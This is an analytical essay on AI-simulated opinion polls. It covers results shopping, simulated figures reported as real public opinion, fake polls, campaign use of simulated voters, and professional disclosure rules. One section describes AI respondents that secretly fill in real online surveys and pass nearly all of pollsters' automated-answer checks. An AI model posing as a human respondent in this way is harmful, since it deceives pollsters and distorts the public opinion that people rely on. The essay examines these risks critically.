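A sponsor can quickly get a wanted result by rerunning a simulation. Suppose real support for a policy is 45%, and simulations under different defensible settings miss it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8 points. Each attempt has a 27% chance of showing majority support. If the errors are independent, ten attempts have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Errors that the models share would lower that figure, but the sponsor can make a hundred attempts in an afternoon. Sponsors of real polls can also withhold unwelcome results, but each new poll takes time and money.

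In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) call this "results shopping" and expect it to tempt rival factions inside political parties. Cummins's results show that a sponsor could do it, but neither study documents one who did.

### Simulated and invented polls in the news

In March 2026, the news site Axios reported that nearly nine in ten Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem. The figure came from AI agents that Aaru had simulated for the organisation Heartland Forward. The release explained this at the bottom, according to FiftyPlusOne, but Axios's article looked like a report of any other poll. Axios later added a note, quoted in Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, that identifies Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm". So simulated polls have been reported as public opinion. The case isn't evidence of deliberate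 deception, since Aaru had disclosed its method, and nobody has shown that the figure changed a policy.

Two hoaxes that year involved real deception, although the numbers were apparently made up rather than simulated. One was Wedgewood, and the other was Median Strategies, an unknown firm that published polls of two American races in the summer. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes Median's poll of the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, which put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley. Crowley won by half a point. Another fake poll gave Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, a lead of nearly 12 points, and her campaign shared it on social media. PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* reports that the campaign later deleted the post, and that the main independent aggregators had excluded Median's polls.

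A simulation could make such a hoax more convincing by supplying thousands of complete, plausible questionnaires. FiftyPlusOne caught Wedgewood by examining the firm's raw data. Simulated data might have passed a quick check, but closer analysis may expose them. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, simple classifiers could distinguish every model's answers from real ones. Given one random real respondent and one simulated one, the typical classifier would correctly tell which was which 99% of the time. But the classifiers had real answers to the same questionnaire for comparison, which a journalist checking a new poll wouldn't have.

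Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries about a slower effect. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), she describes political leaders who use AI to learn what the public thinks and then repeat it to the public. People may adjust their views to what they believe most others think, so a wrong estimate could partly come true, though nobody has yet measured this.

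### Campaigns and simulated voters

Campaigns have had access to simulated voters for several years. FiftyPlusOne mentions a 2024 report by the news site Semafor that Aaru was using AI agents instead of people in election work. It isn't clear how many campaigns rely on simulated voters, or for which decisions.

*Fake Plastic Voters* proposes rules for parties that want to replace focus groups, the small guided discussions in which voters react to ideas and to one another, with simulated ones. The rules depend first on the group's purpose. Novelli and colleagues think a party that wants to learn how voters form and defend their views in conversation always needs real people, because simulated participants drift out of character, agree too readily and lose minority opinions. If the party only wants to compare messages, whether it can use simulated participants depends on how serious a mistake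 would be.

| Use of the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Simulated voters, even without real data behind them |
| Limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Simulated voters built from real data, preferably checked with people |
| Paid advertising or targeting of voters | A simulation that people have helped to calibrate, then a test on real voters before launch |

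The rules rest on judgement and earlier research, not on a trial of whether parties that follow them make better decisions. Novelli and colleagues also warn that parties may lose the ability to interpret real voters if they stop practising, though this too is a prediction. A strategist who has worked for years with tidy simulated transcripts, for example, may miss the difference between polite agreement and enthusiasm.

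The best public evidence on election accuracy is Verasight's test on 14 Senate races in 2026. Its researchers simulated 1,000 voters per state with GPT-6-sol and fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day, so the model couldn't have seen the results. They compared the simulation and that day's polling averages with preliminary returns.

| | Simulated polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
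| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, built the simulation itself, and fourteen races are too few for one extra winner to mean much. The typical error is a root-mean-square, so the shared lean can be removed, which leaves $\sqrt{8.3^2-5.7^2}\approx6.0$ points for the simulation and $\sqrt{6.4^2-3.8^2}\approx5.1$ for the polls. Much of the simulation's disadvantage therefore came from a stronger lean in one direction, to which the researchers may have contributed by matching their simulated electorate to the 2024 result.

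The errors within groups matter more to a campaign. The simulation mostly got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size, and it was least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Their support or turnout is the most uncertain, so a campaign that relied on the simulation could easily neglect the people it most needed to reach.

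Campaigns could also use simulated audiences to refine messages that mislead or frighten people. Novelli and colleagues would forbid parties from using simulations of a rival's voters to design attacks on that rival. They would also forbid using simulations to tune messages that discourage particular groups from voting, or to refine disinformation. They give no example of anyone doing these things. The rule about a rival's voters is harder to defend than the others, since parties have long studied their opponents' supporters with real polls and focus groups, and criticism of a rival can be accurate.

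### AI programs that pose as survey-takers

A separate problem is that AI programs can damage real surveys by secretly filling them in. Unlike a researcher running a simulation, the pollster believes these respondents are people. Better personas make this deception easier.

Digital Watch's *Poll manipulation by AI threatens democratic accuracy, according to a new study* describes Dartmouth research in which an AI respondent passed nearly all the tests that pollsters use to catch inattentive or automated answers. A few dozen such answers would have reversed the outcome predicted by several major polls before the 2024 American election, because the race was close. For example, if 510 people in a poll of 1,000 favour one candidate and 490 the other, 30 false answers for the second candidate are enough to change the leader.

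This demonstration shows what somebody could do, but most false respondents have simpler motives. In a Pew study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) describes people who rush through surveys to collect rewards. In an online poll of 11,114 Americans in November 2024, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Only about 1% of the written answers looked AI-generated, though subtler ones could have gone unnoticed and the share may well have grown since. New Statesman (2026) reports that real respondents also use language models to answer faster.

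The problem mainly affects online polls that anyone can join. Mercer says panels that recruit people offline by random sampling are generally unaffected. Calibrating a simulation with an open online poll therefore risks matching it partly to other AI answers.

### Does inaccuracy protect the public?

An inaccurate simulation is a poor tool for both health agencies and manipulators. If a model wrongly predicts what Kenyans fear about vaccines, it will also wrongly predict which false rumour would alarm them. More accurate simulations would reduce honest mistakes but could also make manipulation more effective.

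A simple model shows how closely the two are linked. Suppose someone has ten messages and uses the one that the simulation ranks first. If real and simulated effects follow a joint normal distribution, the expected gain over an average message is about

$$1.54\,\rho\,\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the real effects and $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real effects. Raising $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the gain, whether the messages encourage or discourage vaccination.

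The inaccuracy of AI personas gives people little protection against manipulation. A manipulator can send out many messages and ignore the ones that fail, while a health agency is responsible for the people it fails to reach. Manipulators can also test messages on real people online. The American experiments suggest that a model that estimates public opinion poorly may still rank messages well.

Accuracy doesn't matter to the sponsor of a fake poll, who wants a particular number whether or not it is true. Closing the gap would therefore do little to prevent fake polls, and might make them harder to detect. The trade-off arises mainly with persuasion, and would matter most in countries that models now simulate badly. More accurate simulations could bring people there better public services, but would remove whatever protection from persuasion the errors had given them. No study seems to have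 measured the size of either effect.

### Disclosure and professional rules

Professional associations have started by addressing how researchers label AI-generated data. In June 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised its *Code of Ethics* (2026), which defines participants in opinion research as human beings and so excludes digital twins and other AI-generated respondents. A March draft, AAPOR's *Proposed Code for member review* (2026), would also have researchers identify any AI-generated cases in a study and not call AI-created data a "poll" or "survey".

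A code like this can't stop a company that ignores it. The maternal-health figures show that a note at the bottom of a release isn't enough, because a journalist can copy the number without the note. A label in the headline or next to the percentage would be harder to leave out. After the Median hoax, AAPOR (2026) advised journalists to ask how a poll was done, especially if its results are surprising.

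AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report from May 2026, proposes a standard way to disclose how a study used AI, along with principles for human oversight. Ricottone's notes on the report list three uses for simulated respondents: testing a questionnaire, filling in missing answers and replacing the survey. The notes describe replacement as the riskiest.

Real people whose answers go into a simulation need protection too. *Code in Action*, the Insights Association's guidance for market researchers, points out that participants may not expect a company to build simulated respondents from their answers, and says consent forms should cover this.

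### Fixed settings and human checks

Disclosure doesn't prevent results shopping, because a sponsor can disclose that a result is simulated without mentioning the others it discarded. Cummins recommends that researchers state in advance, ideally in a public registration, what the simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with and how they will judge success. They should also list the plausible settings and report how the result varies across them. Novelli and colleagues add that the team that commissions a simulation shouldn't interpret it, and that high-stakes uses need an outside audit.

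Researchers who use real data to choose settings should then test those settings on different people, because a check on a few dozen people can give false confidence. Cummins tried this by splitting the 85 participants in half. In one half, the best settings gave a correlation of 0.169, compared with 0.165 in the real data. In the other half, the same settings gave −0.02, compared with a real figure of 0.357. In the second study, which had 500 people, agreement fell only from 0.877 to 0.804 when the chosen settings were tested on different people.

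A random sample of 100 people can estimate a percentage with a margin of error of about 10 points, small enough to have revealed the 20-point error for the minority in the health agency's simulation. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 400 people. The agency would need that many in every group or country it makes a separate decision for, and it would have to ask them the question the decision depends on. For groups that random panels rarely reach, it may have to send interviewers in person, since an open online poll could include AI answers, which the check is meant to rule out.
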